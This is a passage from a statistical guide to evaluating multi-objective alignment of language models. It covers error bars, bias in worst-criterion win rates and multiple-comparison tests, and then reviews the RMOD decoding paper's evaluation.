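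The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, which often fails when several of them come from one conversation or paraphrase one question. The emotional-support model of Tu and colleagues won on 79% of 406 turns, but the turns came from only 30 conversations. If the turns were independent, the standard error would be 2.0 points. If every turn in a conversation had the same result, it would be 7.4. The clustered standard error finds the right place between these extremes by adding up the deviations within each conversation $c$ before squaring them:

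$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (s_i - \bar s)\Big)^2},$$

where $s_i$ is the result on turn $i$ and $\bar s$ is the average. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times as large as the ordinary one.

Even a standard error of 1.6 points may be too small, because it ignores choices such as the wording of the judge's instructions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that held here, the true standard error would be between 2.6 and 4.0 points.

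### Pairing, and several responses per prompt

A win rate against a reference model is already a paired comparison, since both models answer the same prompts. With mean scores, an evaluator could compute each model's average and standard error separately and then compare the two, but this wastes information. Suppose both models' helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 2 across prompts and a correlation of 0.7, because some prompts are harder for both. At 1,000 prompts, the difference between the means has a standard error of 0.089 if we ignore the correlation and 0.049 if we work from the difference on each prompt. The second method would need only 300 prompts to reach a standard error of 0.089.

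Pairing also helps when two policies are each compared with the same reference model. Suppose one wins on 58% of 1,000 prompts and the other on 55%. If we treat the two win rates as independent, their difference has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the 3-point lead is 1.4 standard errors. If we pair the results by prompt, and the policies have different results on only 20% of the prompts, the standard error falls to 1.4 points and the lead is just over 2 standard errors.

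Drawing several responses per prompt reduces a different kind of noise. The total variance has one part from the choice of prompts and another from the randomness of the responses, and only the second part shrinks when we average over more responses. Miller works through a case in which the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. Applied to a win rate at 1,000 prompts, his figures give these standard errors:

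| Response pairs per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 points |
| 2 | 1.3 points |
| 4 | 1.1 points |
| No limit | 0.9 points |

The evaluator must average the results within each prompt and then compute the standard error over the 1,000 averages. Treating four pairs per prompt as 4,000 independent comparisons would give a standard error of 0.8 points, which would be correct only with 4,000 different prompts. Lowering the sampling temperature is a poor way to reduce noise, because it changes the policy and can increase the variation between prompts.

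How much averaging helps depends on the data. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that, in paired comparisons, the randomness of the answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. On a coding test with 164 questions, two models had to differ by 11 points for a significant result without pairing or averaging, by 8 points with either one, and by 2 to 4 points with both. These answers were scored right or wrong, so the gains for win rates may differ. Wang also warns against using the spread across repeated runs on the same questions as the error bar, since it leaves out the noise from the choice of questions.

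### Why the lowest win rate comes out too low

Suppose a policy's true win rate against the reference model is 50% on each of ten independent criteria. Each measured win rate will land a little above or below 50%. The worst-criterion win rate (B) is the lowest of the ten, so it will almost always be below 50%.

If the $G$ measured win rates have the same true value, the same standard error and a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the expected lowest one is approximately

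$$W - c_G \,\mathrm{SE}\,\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where $c_G$ is 0.56 for two criteria, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. For independent criteria with true win rates of 50%, this gives:

| Criteria | 200 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.0% | 49.1% | 49.6% |
| 5 | 45.9% | 48.2% | 49.2% |
| 10 | 44.6% | 47.6% | 48.9% |

Positive correlation shrinks the bias because the measured win rates tend to rise and fall together. With ten criteria, 1,000 prompts and a correlation of 0.8, the expected minimum is 48.9%. Conflict between criteria increases the bias. The helpfulness and harmlessness reward models that Lee and colleagues tested on general dialogue agreed on 26% of pairs, which for two equally good policies means a correlation of −0.48. With 1,000 prompts, the expected lower win rate is then 48.9%, compared with 49.1% for two independent criteria. The bias almost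 disappears when one criterion is clearly the worst. If the true win rates are 50% and 56%, it is well under a tenth of a percentage point.

The worst-weighting win rate (C) and the worst mean margin (E) have the same bias, since both average over prompts and then take the minimum. Most prompts won at one weighting are also won at neighbouring weightings, so a grid of 101 weightings produces far less bias than 101 independent criteria would. The prompt-level minimum (A) and the all-criteria win rate (D) don't have this bias because they compute a score for each prompt and then average the scores, so the ordinary standard error applies.

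A B of 47.6% on ten criteria is therefore not evidence of harm. Comparing the reference model with a second sample of its own responses, using the same prompts, judge and formula, gives a useful benchmark. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes a null test of this kind.

The bias also affects claims about a single criterion chosen because it came last. If all ten criteria are truly at 50%, there is a 22% chance that at least one has a 95% interval entirely below 50%. An evaluator who checks ten criteria and then reports that "the policy is worse on harmlessness" needs to correct for having made ten comparisons. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by ten.

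### Bootstrapping the minimum

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Miller considers it unnecessary for a plain average, but a minimum has no simple standard error formula. The evaluator draws 1,000 prompts at random from the 1,000 in the test set, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each prompt keeps all its responses and criterion scores, which preserves the correlations. If the prompts come in conversations, the evaluator draws whole conversations. The evaluator then recomputes every win rate and takes the minimum again, even if a different criterion is now the lowest. For C, this means repeating the search over weightings. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results forms the usual percentile interval.

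Resampling works well when one criterion is clearly the worst, but badly when several are nearly tied. The measured win rates already contain noise and resampling adds more, so the resampled minimum tends to fall below the measured one. With ten independent criteria that all have a true win rate of 50%, the measured minimum averages 47.6% and the resampled minimum averages 46.6%. Adding the one-point drop back to correct for bias gives 48.6%, which is still 1.4 points too low.

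Under a normal approximation, the 95% percentile interval for B misses the true value of 50% in 12% of test sets with two level criteria, 69% with five and more than 99% with ten. Nearly all of the intervals that miss lie below the true value, so they are safe for claiming an improvement but misleading as a description of the policy.

A more reliable interval starts with one interval per criterion, each wide enough that all of them contain their true values at once with 95% confidence. The interval for the minimum then runs from the lowest lower limit to the lowest upper limit. With ten criteria and 1,000 prompts, Bonferroni's correction makes each criterion's interval extend about 4.4 points on either side of its estimate.

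### Claiming a win on every criterion

An evaluator who tests ten criteria needs to correct for multiple comparisons for some claims but not others. Claiming that the policy is better on at least one criterion requires a correction, because even if it is no better on any of them, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one pass. To claim that the policy is better on all ten, the evaluator can test each criterion at the ordinary 5% level and make the claim only if all ten pass.

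This is the intersection-union test, which Berger (1982) developed in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*. If the claim is false, the policy's true win rate is 50% or less on at least one criterion. The evaluator will still make the claim only if that criterion passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. This limit holds regardless of how many criteria there are or how they are correlated.

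With 1,000 prompts, a criterion passes if its measured win rate is above 52.6%, which is 50% plus 1.645 standard errors. The whole test therefore passes if B is above 52.6%, with no adjustment for the downward bias.

The same reasoning applies to C, even though there are infinitely many weightings. The weighting with the lowest true win rate doesn't depend on the data, and the evaluator can make a false claim only if the policy passes at that weighting. If C is above 52.6%, the evaluator can claim a win at every plausible weighting, provided the search has found the lowest observed win rate.

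The price is power, the chance of passing when the policy really is better. With a true win rate of 55%, a single criterion passes 94% of the time at 1,000 prompts. Several independent criteria must all be lucky together:

| Criteria, each with a true win rate of 55% | Chance that all pass at 1,000 prompts | Prompts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 850 |
| 2 | 88% | 1,070 |
| 5 | 72% | 1,350 |
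| 10 | 52% | 1,550 |

Positive correlation between the criteria raises these chances. Bonferroni's correction is unnecessary here, and applying it to ten criteria would raise the threshold to 54.1% and lower the chance of passing all ten from 52% to 4%.

Drug regulators use the same rule when a drug must succeed on each of several outcomes, called co-primary endpoints. An Alzheimer's drug, for example, may have to show a benefit in both cognition and daily functioning. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) requires no correction but warns about the loss of power, which trial designers usually offset by enrolling more patients. Drug trials tend to use a stricter one-sided level of 2.5%, at which the chances in the table fall to 55% for five criteria and 30% for ten.

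### Criteria that only must not get worse

Teams often don't expect a gain on every criterion. A team that tuned a model for helpfulness may want to know only that harmlessness has not suffered. If the true harmlessness win rate is exactly 50%, no finite test can show that it is at least 50%, so the team must choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss it would accept. With a margin of 3 points, it must show that the true win rate is above 47%.

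With a non-inferiority margin of 3 points and 1,000 prompts, the measured win rate on harmlessness must exceed 49.6%. A policy with no change in harmlessness passes only 60% of the time, and raising that to 90% would take about 2,400 prompts. With a margin of 5 points, the policy passes 94% of the time at 1,000 prompts. The team can require both a real gain on helpfulness and non-inferiority on harmlessness, each at the 5% level, without a correction, because this is still an intersection-union test.

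A result of "no significant difference" does not rule out a serious loss. If a model wins on harmlessness in 44 of 100 prompts, the 95% interval for its win rate runs from about 34% to 54%. The drop is not significant because the interval includes 50%, but the true win rate could plausibly be near 34%.

The team has to set the margin before seeing the results, and it should reflect how large a loss users could tolerate. For safety, a margin on the mean score or on the rate of serious failures is easier to defend than one on the win rate, which ignores the size of each loss. Small losses can add up over several releases. If each of five releases wins 47% of comparisons with the one before, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the last wins only about 35% against the original model. This is another reason to keep an older model as a second reference.

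### Choosing and reporting on the same data

Choosing the best of several checkpoints biases its measured win rate upward. If ten checkpoints are all level with the reference model and their errors are independent, the best will show a win rate of about 52.4% on 1,000 prompts and have a 40% chance of passing the 52.6% bar. Trying several values of K, weightings or judge instructions and reporting the best result creates the same bias. This bias can offset the downward bias from taking the minimum across criteria. With ten level checkpoints and five criteria, the highest B is typically about 49.7%, which is close to the true 50% only by coincidence.

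The usual remedy is to split the prompts, choose on one half and report on the other. With 500 prompts left for the report, the standard error rises from 1.6 to 2.2 points. Comparisons among many models need care even without a selection step. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 questions and concludes that claims that one model beats another require both pairing results by question and correcting for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that implements decades-old methods for such analyses.

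#### When the judge's own noise selects the winner

A prompted judge may score the same response 7 on one call and 8 on the next. When the judge picks the best of K responses, this noise inflates the winning score. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, study how to avoid this by scoring each response several times. With three scores per response, their estimator uses the first two to pick the winner and the third to evaluate it. It then rotates the roles so that each score is used for evaluation once, and averages the three results.

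They prove that with $S$ scores per response, an exactly unbiased estimate is possible only for a selection rule that uses fewer than $S$ of them. To evaluate a rule that uses all $S$, the evaluator needs one new score for the selected response.

Removing the bias can increase the random error. In one simulation with eight responses and 16 scores each, where two responses tied for best, the mean squared error was 0.118 for the Holdout estimator and 0.063 for reporting the highest average. When all eight responses were equally good and the policy chose among four of them, Holdout had the lower error, 0.045 against 0.080.

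Shah and Li also compared three ways of evaluating a policy that selects the best of eight responses on a single score. The figures are typical errors for one prompt:

| Method | 4 scores per response | 8 scores per response |
|---|---|---|
| Report the winning score | 0.845 | 0.831 |
| Select on the first score, evaluate the winner on new ones | 0.379 | 0.271 |
| Rotate the roles of all scores | 0.240 | 0.138 |

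Rotation is the most accurate, but with four scores per response it takes 32 judge calls, compared with 11 for the simple split. When the same number of calls was spread over many prompts, the simple split had about a fifth less variance than rotation. Anyone paying per call should therefore probably rescore only the winners and use more prompts.

All the data were synthetic. The guarantee requires the errors on repeated calls to be independent. In a simulation where the errors had a correlation of 0.4, the estimate was 0.135 too high, with a noise standard deviation of 0.4. Repeated calls can't remove a bias that is the same on every call, and they don't help at all if the reward model always gives a response the same score. The theory also covers only one score per call, not several criteria.

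#### Choosing K from a small number of labels

*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to choose K when true quality is expensive to measure. The evaluator has one labelled response per prompt from the reference model and can generate and score more responses without labels. The aim is to use the same labels to estimate the quality of best-of-K for many values of K.

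The method depends on a convenient property of best-of-K. If a response scores higher than a share $F$ of the reference model's responses, and there are no ties, best-of-K is $K F^{K-1}$ times as likely to return it as the reference model is. For K = 16, this weight is 0.0005 for a response of median score and 7.4 for one at the 95th percentile. The estimator, BoN-DR, combines these weights with a model that predicts quality:

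$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[\hat v_i + K F_i^{K-1}\,(y_i - \hat y_i)\Big].$$

Here $\hat v_i$ is the average predicted quality of the response that best-of-K would choose for prompt $i$, $y_i$ is the label on the one labelled response, and $\hat y_i$ is the prediction for that response. The second term corrects for prediction errors, so the estimate is unbiased even if the prediction model is poor.

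The estimate is less precise at large K, because few labelled responses score high enough to get much weight. In a test on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 3,973 labelled prompts gave an effective sample size of only about 25 at K = 256. The nominal 95% intervals then contained the true value in only 75% to 90% of repetitions, depending on the models.

Schweisthal and colleagues then compare two rules for choosing K. One takes the K with the highest estimated quality. The other, Safe Improvement, computes a lower limit on the gain over the reference model for each K, wide enough to hold for all of them at once, and picks the K with the highest limit. If no limit is above zero, it keeps K = 1. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for two pairs of reference model and reward model:

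| Rule | Qwen3.5-4B, weak reward model | Gemma-2-2B, strong reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Always K = 256 | −1.50 | +23.71 |
| Highest estimate | −0.82 | +22.91 |
| Safe Improvement | −0.19 | +20.57 |

In the Qwen test, every K above 1 reduced accuracy. Choosing the K with the highest estimate led to a harmful choice in 73% of repetitions. Safe Improvement did much better, at 14%, but this is still well above the intended 5%, probably because the intervals are too narrow at large K. Its rate of harmful choices rose to 33% when the researchers also allowed K = 512. The method therefore includes leaving out values of K that the labels can't support.

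By the same reasoning, an evaluator who accepts an option only if it wins on every criterion needs to correct for the number of options tried, not the number of criteria. If the evaluator tries eight values of K, Bonferroni's correction divides 5% by eight, which raises the bar for B at 1,000 prompts from 52.6% to about 54%, whether there are two criteria or ten.

### What to fix before seeing the data

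1. The exact claim, including the formula, the plausible weightings, the scale and the tie rule.
2. Which criteria must improve and which must only not get worse, with a margin for each of the latter.
3. The significance level, and enough prompts for a good chance of passing every test together.
4. The unit of analysis (a prompt or a whole conversation) and the number of responses per prompt.
5. The checkpoints, values of K and judge settings to try, and either a separate set of prompts for the final result or a correction for the number of options.
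6. The judges, and the rule for combining them.

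## A published evaluation checked step by step

The paper by Son and colleagues that introduced the prompt-level minimum win rate (A) is useful to check because it treats the weights as unknown and scores the same method with two kinds of judge. The two kinds of judge give different estimates of how much the method helps.

### How the method builds a response

Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD) does not change the language model's parameters. It writes a response in blocks of, for example, 16 tokens, and picks each block from several candidates. Comparing unfinished responses requires predicting how each will score when complete, so Son and colleagues train a value function $V_g(z)$ for each criterion $g$. It estimates the final score on $g$ if the response continues with block $z$ and the reference model writes the rest. The training data are four reference responses to each prompt,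 with the reward models' scores for the finished text.

RMOD treats the choice of block as a game. The policy tries to raise the weighted score, and an opponent picks the weights that make it lowest:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{w}\;\; \lambda \sum_g w_g\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}[V_g(z)] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A larger $\lambda$ lets the policy move further from the reference model, so $\lambda$ works like $1/\beta$ in the usual alignment objective. For fixed weights, the best policy is the familiar one, which multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(\lambda \sum_g w_g V_g(z))$ and rescales. Because the objective is concave in the policy and linear in the weights, the maximum and minimum can change places. Inserting the known best policy then leaves a problem in the weights alone:

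$$\min_{w}\; \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\Big(\lambda \sum_g w_g V_g(z)\Big)\Big].$$

This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and it has only one unknown per criterion. At the solution, all criteria with a positive weight have the same expected score, and no other criterion scores lower.

Because the practical algorithm can't average over every possible block, it draws K blocks from the reference model. It starts with equal weights, adjusts them for a fixed number of steps, and keeps the block with the highest weighted score. It then does the same for the next block. If one block is long enough to hold the whole response, the method becomes a version of best-of-K.

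Suppose K = 3, $\lambda = 1$, and the value functions predict these final scores (the numbers are invented). The exact solution weights helpfulness at 0.32 and harmlessness at 0.68.

| Block | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Equal weights | Worst-case weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.00 | 2.36 |

Equal weights select block 1 and RMOD selects block 3, but block 2 has the highest minimum score. The policy described in the theory chooses at random, taking block 3 about 42% of the time, and has an expected score of 2.14 on each criterion. The practical algorithm always takes block 3, whose lowest predicted score is 1. It recomputes the weights for every block, so it can compensate by favouring helpfulness in the next one.

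In practice, $\lambda$ also has a different effect than in the exact problem. Son and colleagues report that a small $\lambda$ makes RMOD behave like equal weights. In the exact problem, a small $\lambda$ should hardly let the policy move from the reference model, so the opponent puts all the weight on whichever criterion the reference model does worst on. In the example, that happens at $\lambda = 0.1$, while $\lambda = 10$ gives harmlessness a weight of only 0.61. A likely explanation is that the algorithm starts from equal weights and takes smaller steps when $\lambda$ is small, so it stops before it reaches the worst case. If so, RMOD at $\lambda = 0.5$, the value used for the main dialogue test, may be closer to equal weights than its description suggests.

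### What the experiments covered

The reference model throughout is gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Test prompts | Criteria | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH (dialogue) | 1,024 | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Two reward models built on GPT-2 large |
| UltraFeedback (varied requests) | 956 | Instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness, conciseness | ArmoRM, a reward model with a separate output for each |
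| ValuePrism (one-sentence comments on a situation) | 1,000 | Up to ten values, such as autonomy and justice | Kaleido-XL, which estimates the probability that a comment supports a value |

The most informative baseline is blockwise decoding with equal weights, which Son and colleagues call Uniform. It uses the same value functions and number of candidates as RMOD, so any difference in results comes from the weights. On HH, they also trained models on both rewards at once. MO-GRPO uses reinforcement learning on the equally weighted sum of the rewards, and MO-DPO trains on response pairs ranked by that sum. Other baselines optimize one criterion, average the parameters of single-criterion models, or combine those models' predictions.

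Uniform is a fairly weak baseline on UltraFeedback. Four of the five criteria measure some form of answer quality, and Tsoi and Dönmez found that three of them correlate with the fourth, helpfulness, at 0.81 to 0.88 on the same dataset. Equal weights therefore give about four fifths of the total to one broad quality and one fifth to conciseness, which comes out worst. RMOD outperforms Uniform by giving conciseness more weight. A baseline with half the weight on conciseness and an eighth on each of the other criteria would show whether changing the weights from block to block improves on better fixed weights.

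On ValuePrism, the lowest score falls for both RMOD and Uniform as the number of values grows. Son and colleagues suggest that more values bring more trade-offs. Part of the fall is also arithmetic, because adding a criterion can never raise a given response's minimum score. They also added the values in reverse order and found a much lower lowest score with only two values, which they take as a sign that one value is especially difficult. It must be one of the last two in the original order, responsibility or the right to property. A comment on a situation unrelated to property may score low on the right to property without being a bad comment. RMOD scored higher than Uniform at every number of values, which is better evidence for the method than how high either one scored.

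### The weightings and the formula

RMOD assumes no information about the weights, so the plausible set contains every weighting, including those that ignore helpfulness or harmlessness. Its opponent can also choose new weights for each block. In one UltraFeedback response, the weight moved back and forth mainly between conciseness and honesty. A user's priorities don't change every 16 tokens, so the changing weights are a way to keep the response balanced, not a model of a user.

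Formula A can also compare the two responses on different criteria, and a model can score high on it yet lose under every fixed weighting. To claim that RMOD beats the reference model whatever the weights are, Son and colleagues would need the worst-weighting win rate (C). They could compute it on HH without generating new responses, because each response already has scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

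A also differs slightly from what the game maximizes. The game maximizes the lowest expected score, so a policy that alternates between very helpful and very harmless responses to the same prompt can do well in it. That policy would do worse on A, which averages the lowest score of each response. The theorem about the game therefore guarantees nothing about A, though this doesn't invalidate the comparison.

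### Was the HH scale arbitrary?

For UltraFeedback, Son and colleagues normalized each reward using its mean and standard deviation over reference responses in the training data, and kept those constants for the test, which is sound practice. For the HH experiment, they name the reward models, the value function and the length limit, but don't mention normalization. This suggests that they used raw scores, and the public code should show whether they did.

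If the scores are raw, their arbitrary zero points affect the method as well as the measurement. Suppose someone adds 10 to every helpfulness score in the three-block example. Harmlessness is then the lower score for every block, so the exact worst-case weights put all the weight on harmlessness at any value of $\lambda$, and RMOD would maximize harmlessness alone.

A mild version of this may have happened. Son and colleagues describe harmlessness as the worst reward on HH, and RMOD concentrated on it as $\lambda$ grew. Equal weights raised helpfulness much more than harmlessness. These results could mean that gemma-2-2b-it is weaker on harmlessness, or only that the harmlessness model scores on a lower scale. Recomputing A after a small shift in one reward would show how much the result depends on the scale.

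### What the reward models reported

In the evaluation by reward models, RMOD beat its baselines on HH by up to 20% in worst-case win rate. This is the largest of several gaps, and some of the baselines optimize one criterion and neglect the other. It is also unclear whether the 20% is in percentage points or is a relative increase. A rise from 50% to 60%, for example, is ten percentage points but a 20% relative increase. On UltraFeedback, RMOD's win rate against the reference model was above 57%.

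The evaluation used the same reward models to train the value functions and to score the results. On HH, training and scoring were even more closely linked, because the value function for both criteria started from the parameters of the harmlessness reward model. The developer, Ray2333, reports that the harmlessness model orders 73.7% of test pairs correctly (*gpt2 large harmless reward model*) and the helpfulness model 72.6% (*gpt2 large helpful reward model*). These figures are respectable for noisy human labels, but a policy could still exploit the many remaining errors. Each model was also trained on only one half of the HH data, so the harmlessness model's training data excluded the ordinary requests in the helpfulness half.

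Blockwise selection puts strong optimization pressure on those errors. A response of 256 tokens contains 16 blocks of 16 tokens, so with K = 16 the algorithm generates 4,096 tokens. Best-of-16 on whole responses generates the same number but makes one choice instead of 16. Each choice can add at most 1.84 to the KL divergence, so the limit is about 29 for blockwise selection and 1.84 for best-of-16. With only four candidates, the limit for blockwise selection is still about 10, so it could move further than best-of-16 towards responses that the reward models score highly. This is probably partly why it got a higher worst-case reward. The fall in HH win rates with longer blocks fits the same explanation.

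### What GPT-4o reported

The conference version adds GPT-4o as a second judge, with a separate prompt for each criterion. This table lists that version's values of A, their 95% intervals, and RMOD's lead in standard errors. The last two columns are calculated assuming that GPT-4o judged all 1,024 prompts and that the methods' results are independent.

| Method | A by GPT-4o | 95% interval | RMOD's lead in standard errors |
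|---|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 59.1% | 56.1–62.1% | |
| Best-of-16 on helpfulness alone | 58.5% | 55.5–61.5% | 0.3 |
| Model fine-tuned on RMOD's responses | 57.9% | 54.9–60.9% | 0.6 |
| Uniform (equal weights) | 57.6% | 54.6–60.6% | 0.7 |
| MO-GRPO | 54.6% | 51.6–57.6% | 2.1 |
| MO-DPO | 52.8% | 49.7–55.9% | 2.9 |
| Best-of-16 on the lowest reward | 52.6% | 49.5–55.7% | 3.0 |

Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. RMOD is nearly six standard errors above 50%, so chance can't explain its win over the reference model. The result would hold even if the judge wrongly favoured RMOD on up to 9% of prompts. If GPT-4o gave whole-number scores, counting ties as losses may have understated RMOD's advantage.

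The comparison with Uniform is much less certain. The 1.5-point difference could be significant in a paired test, but only if the two methods got different results on fewer than 6% of the prompts. Each method samples its own responses, so a rate closer to 40% seems more realistic, which would make the paired standard error 2.0 points. At that rate, an evaluator would need about 14,000 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.5 points.

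RMOD's leads over MO-DPO and best-of-16 on the lowest reward are still significant after a correction for six comparisons. Its lead over MO-GRPO is not, at least in an unpaired test. The model fine-tuned on RMOD's responses is perhaps the most practical method, because it scores about as well as RMOD and needs only one ordinary generation per response.

An earlier preprint of the paper relied on the reward models alone, and its main figure for HH was the lead of up to 20%. The published abstract gives no number and describes RMOD as consistently ahead of the baselines, which matches the order of the GPT-4o results. A reader who remembers only the preprint would still expect a much larger advantage over equal weights than the GPT-4o results showed, and the comparison with equal weights is the one that tests the robust weights.

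### Why selecting for the worst case did badly

The two best-of-16 figures are the strangest. Choosing the response whose lowest reward is highest should be the direct way to raise A. By construction, it would win 94% of the time on the reward models' scores, but it got 52.6% when GPT-4o judged. Choosing on helpfulness alone got 58.5%.

Son and colleagues saw the win rate of the first method fall as K rose to 16 and attributed this to overoptimization of the harmlessness reward model. That is plausible, since the model misorders about a quarter of its test pairs. But RMOD, which also gives harmlessness extra weight, scores 59.1% even though it moves much further from the reference model than best-of-16 can. If the harmlessness model were already so misleading at K = 16, it should have lowered RMOD's score too, unless RMOD's weights stayed close to equal.

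There is another possible explanation, which is an inference and not something the paper reports. GPT-4o's lowest score may usually have been helpfulness, while the reward models' lowest was usually harmlessness. Here is an invented example in which the two judges agree completely about what changed:

| Judge | Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models | Reference | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
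| Reward models | Policy | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | Reference | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | Policy | 6 | 10 | 6 |

Both judges rate the policy's response as less helpful and more harmless. Under A, this is a win by the reward models' scores but a loss by GPT-4o's. Selecting on the lowest reward would then mostly select for harmlessness. GPT-4o's version of A would mostly measure helpfulness, so selecting on helpfulness alone would score well on it.

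This would not be surprising for gemma-2-2b-it. Google had already tuned it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, so GPT-4o may have rated most of its responses as harmless. The 256-token limit would also cut off some long answers, making them less helpful.

GPT-4o's separate scores for each response at K = 1, 4 and 16 would show which explanation is right. If the inference is correct, helpfulness should be the lower score on most prompts, and best-of-16 on the lowest reward should have a harmlessness win rate well above 52.6%. If the harmlessness model is being overoptimized, GPT-4o's harmlessness win rate should fall as K grows. Both explanations could be true. If helpfulness was nearly always the lower score, RMOD's 59.1% is mainly a result about helpfulness, and a team worried about harmlessness would learn little from it.

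### What holds up, and what needs repeating

This evaluation is better than most. GPT-4o was not used to train the value functions and isn't related to the Gemma models, so there is no obvious reason for it to favour either side. Using a separate prompt for each criterion was also good practice. Son and colleagues also report KL divergences and include a test on criteria that do not compete, where a worst-case method helps least and any loss from using it should show up. Their code is public, and they published the unfavourable best-of-K results in an appendix, which is largely why the weaknesses discussed here are visible.

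The choice of settings is harder to assess. On HH, the paper tests five values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10 and blocks of 16, 64 and 256 tokens. If the best values were picked on the test prompts, the reported win rate is a little too high. With five equally good settings and independent errors, the excess would be about 1.8 points, as large as the lead over Uniform. The real excess is probably smaller, because results at neighbouring settings are correlated. It is probably smaller still under GPT-4o evaluation if the settings were chosen using reward model scores.

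The models are old by late 2026. Gemma 2 and GPT-4o date from 2024, and the HH reward models build on GPT-2, from 2019. Their age limits how well the 59.1% predicts results on newer models, because a newer reference model may have less room for improvement and a better reward model may leave fewer errors to exploit. The objection to A and the sizes of the standard errors don't depend on the models' age. No independent replication on newer models seems to have appeared by October 2026.

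A small replication could be useful. It could run the public code on a recent small model, such as the Qwen3.5-4B that Schweisthal and colleagues used, with newer reward models and a current judge from another model family. Comparing RMOD, Uniform and the reference model on two criteria and 1,024 prompts takes 6,144 judge calls. That is too few to resolve a difference of 1.5 points, but it would fill the larger gaps in the published evaluation by showing which criterion is usually the lowest and providing the data to calculate C.

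### A reporting template, filled in for RMOD on HH

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | RMOD improves the worst case across criteria when nobody knows the weights |
| Policy | gemma-2-2b-it with blockwise selection; 16-token blocks, λ = 0.5, at most 256 tokens |
| Reference model | gemma-2-2b-it without selection |
| Criteria | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
| Plausible weightings | All, including those that ignore one criterion |
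| Formula | A. **GAP:** B, C, D and E |
| Ties | Losses under the published formula. **GAP:** tie rate under GPT-4o |
| Scale | **GAP:** no normalization described for HH; how often each criterion is the lowest, for each judge |
| Judges used in training | Two GPT-2 reward models, which also judged the results |
| Independent judge | GPT-4o, with a separate prompt for each criterion |
| Check against people | **GAP:** human labels on a sample of the actual comparisons |
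| Sample | 1,024 prompts |
| Result against the reference | 59.1% by GPT-4o; calculated 95% interval 56.1–62.1% |
| Result against equal weights | Lead of 1.5 points. **GAP:** paired test |
| Choice of settings | Five values of λ and three block sizes tried. **GAP:** whether the test prompts guided the choice |
| KL divergence | Reported; for example, 8.5 for the model fine-tuned on RMOD's responses and 336 for MO-GRPO |
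| Response length | **GAP:** average length for each method, and a win rate adjusted for it |
| Generation needed | K times as many tokens as the reference model |
| Materials | Public code. **GAP:** both judges' scores for every response |
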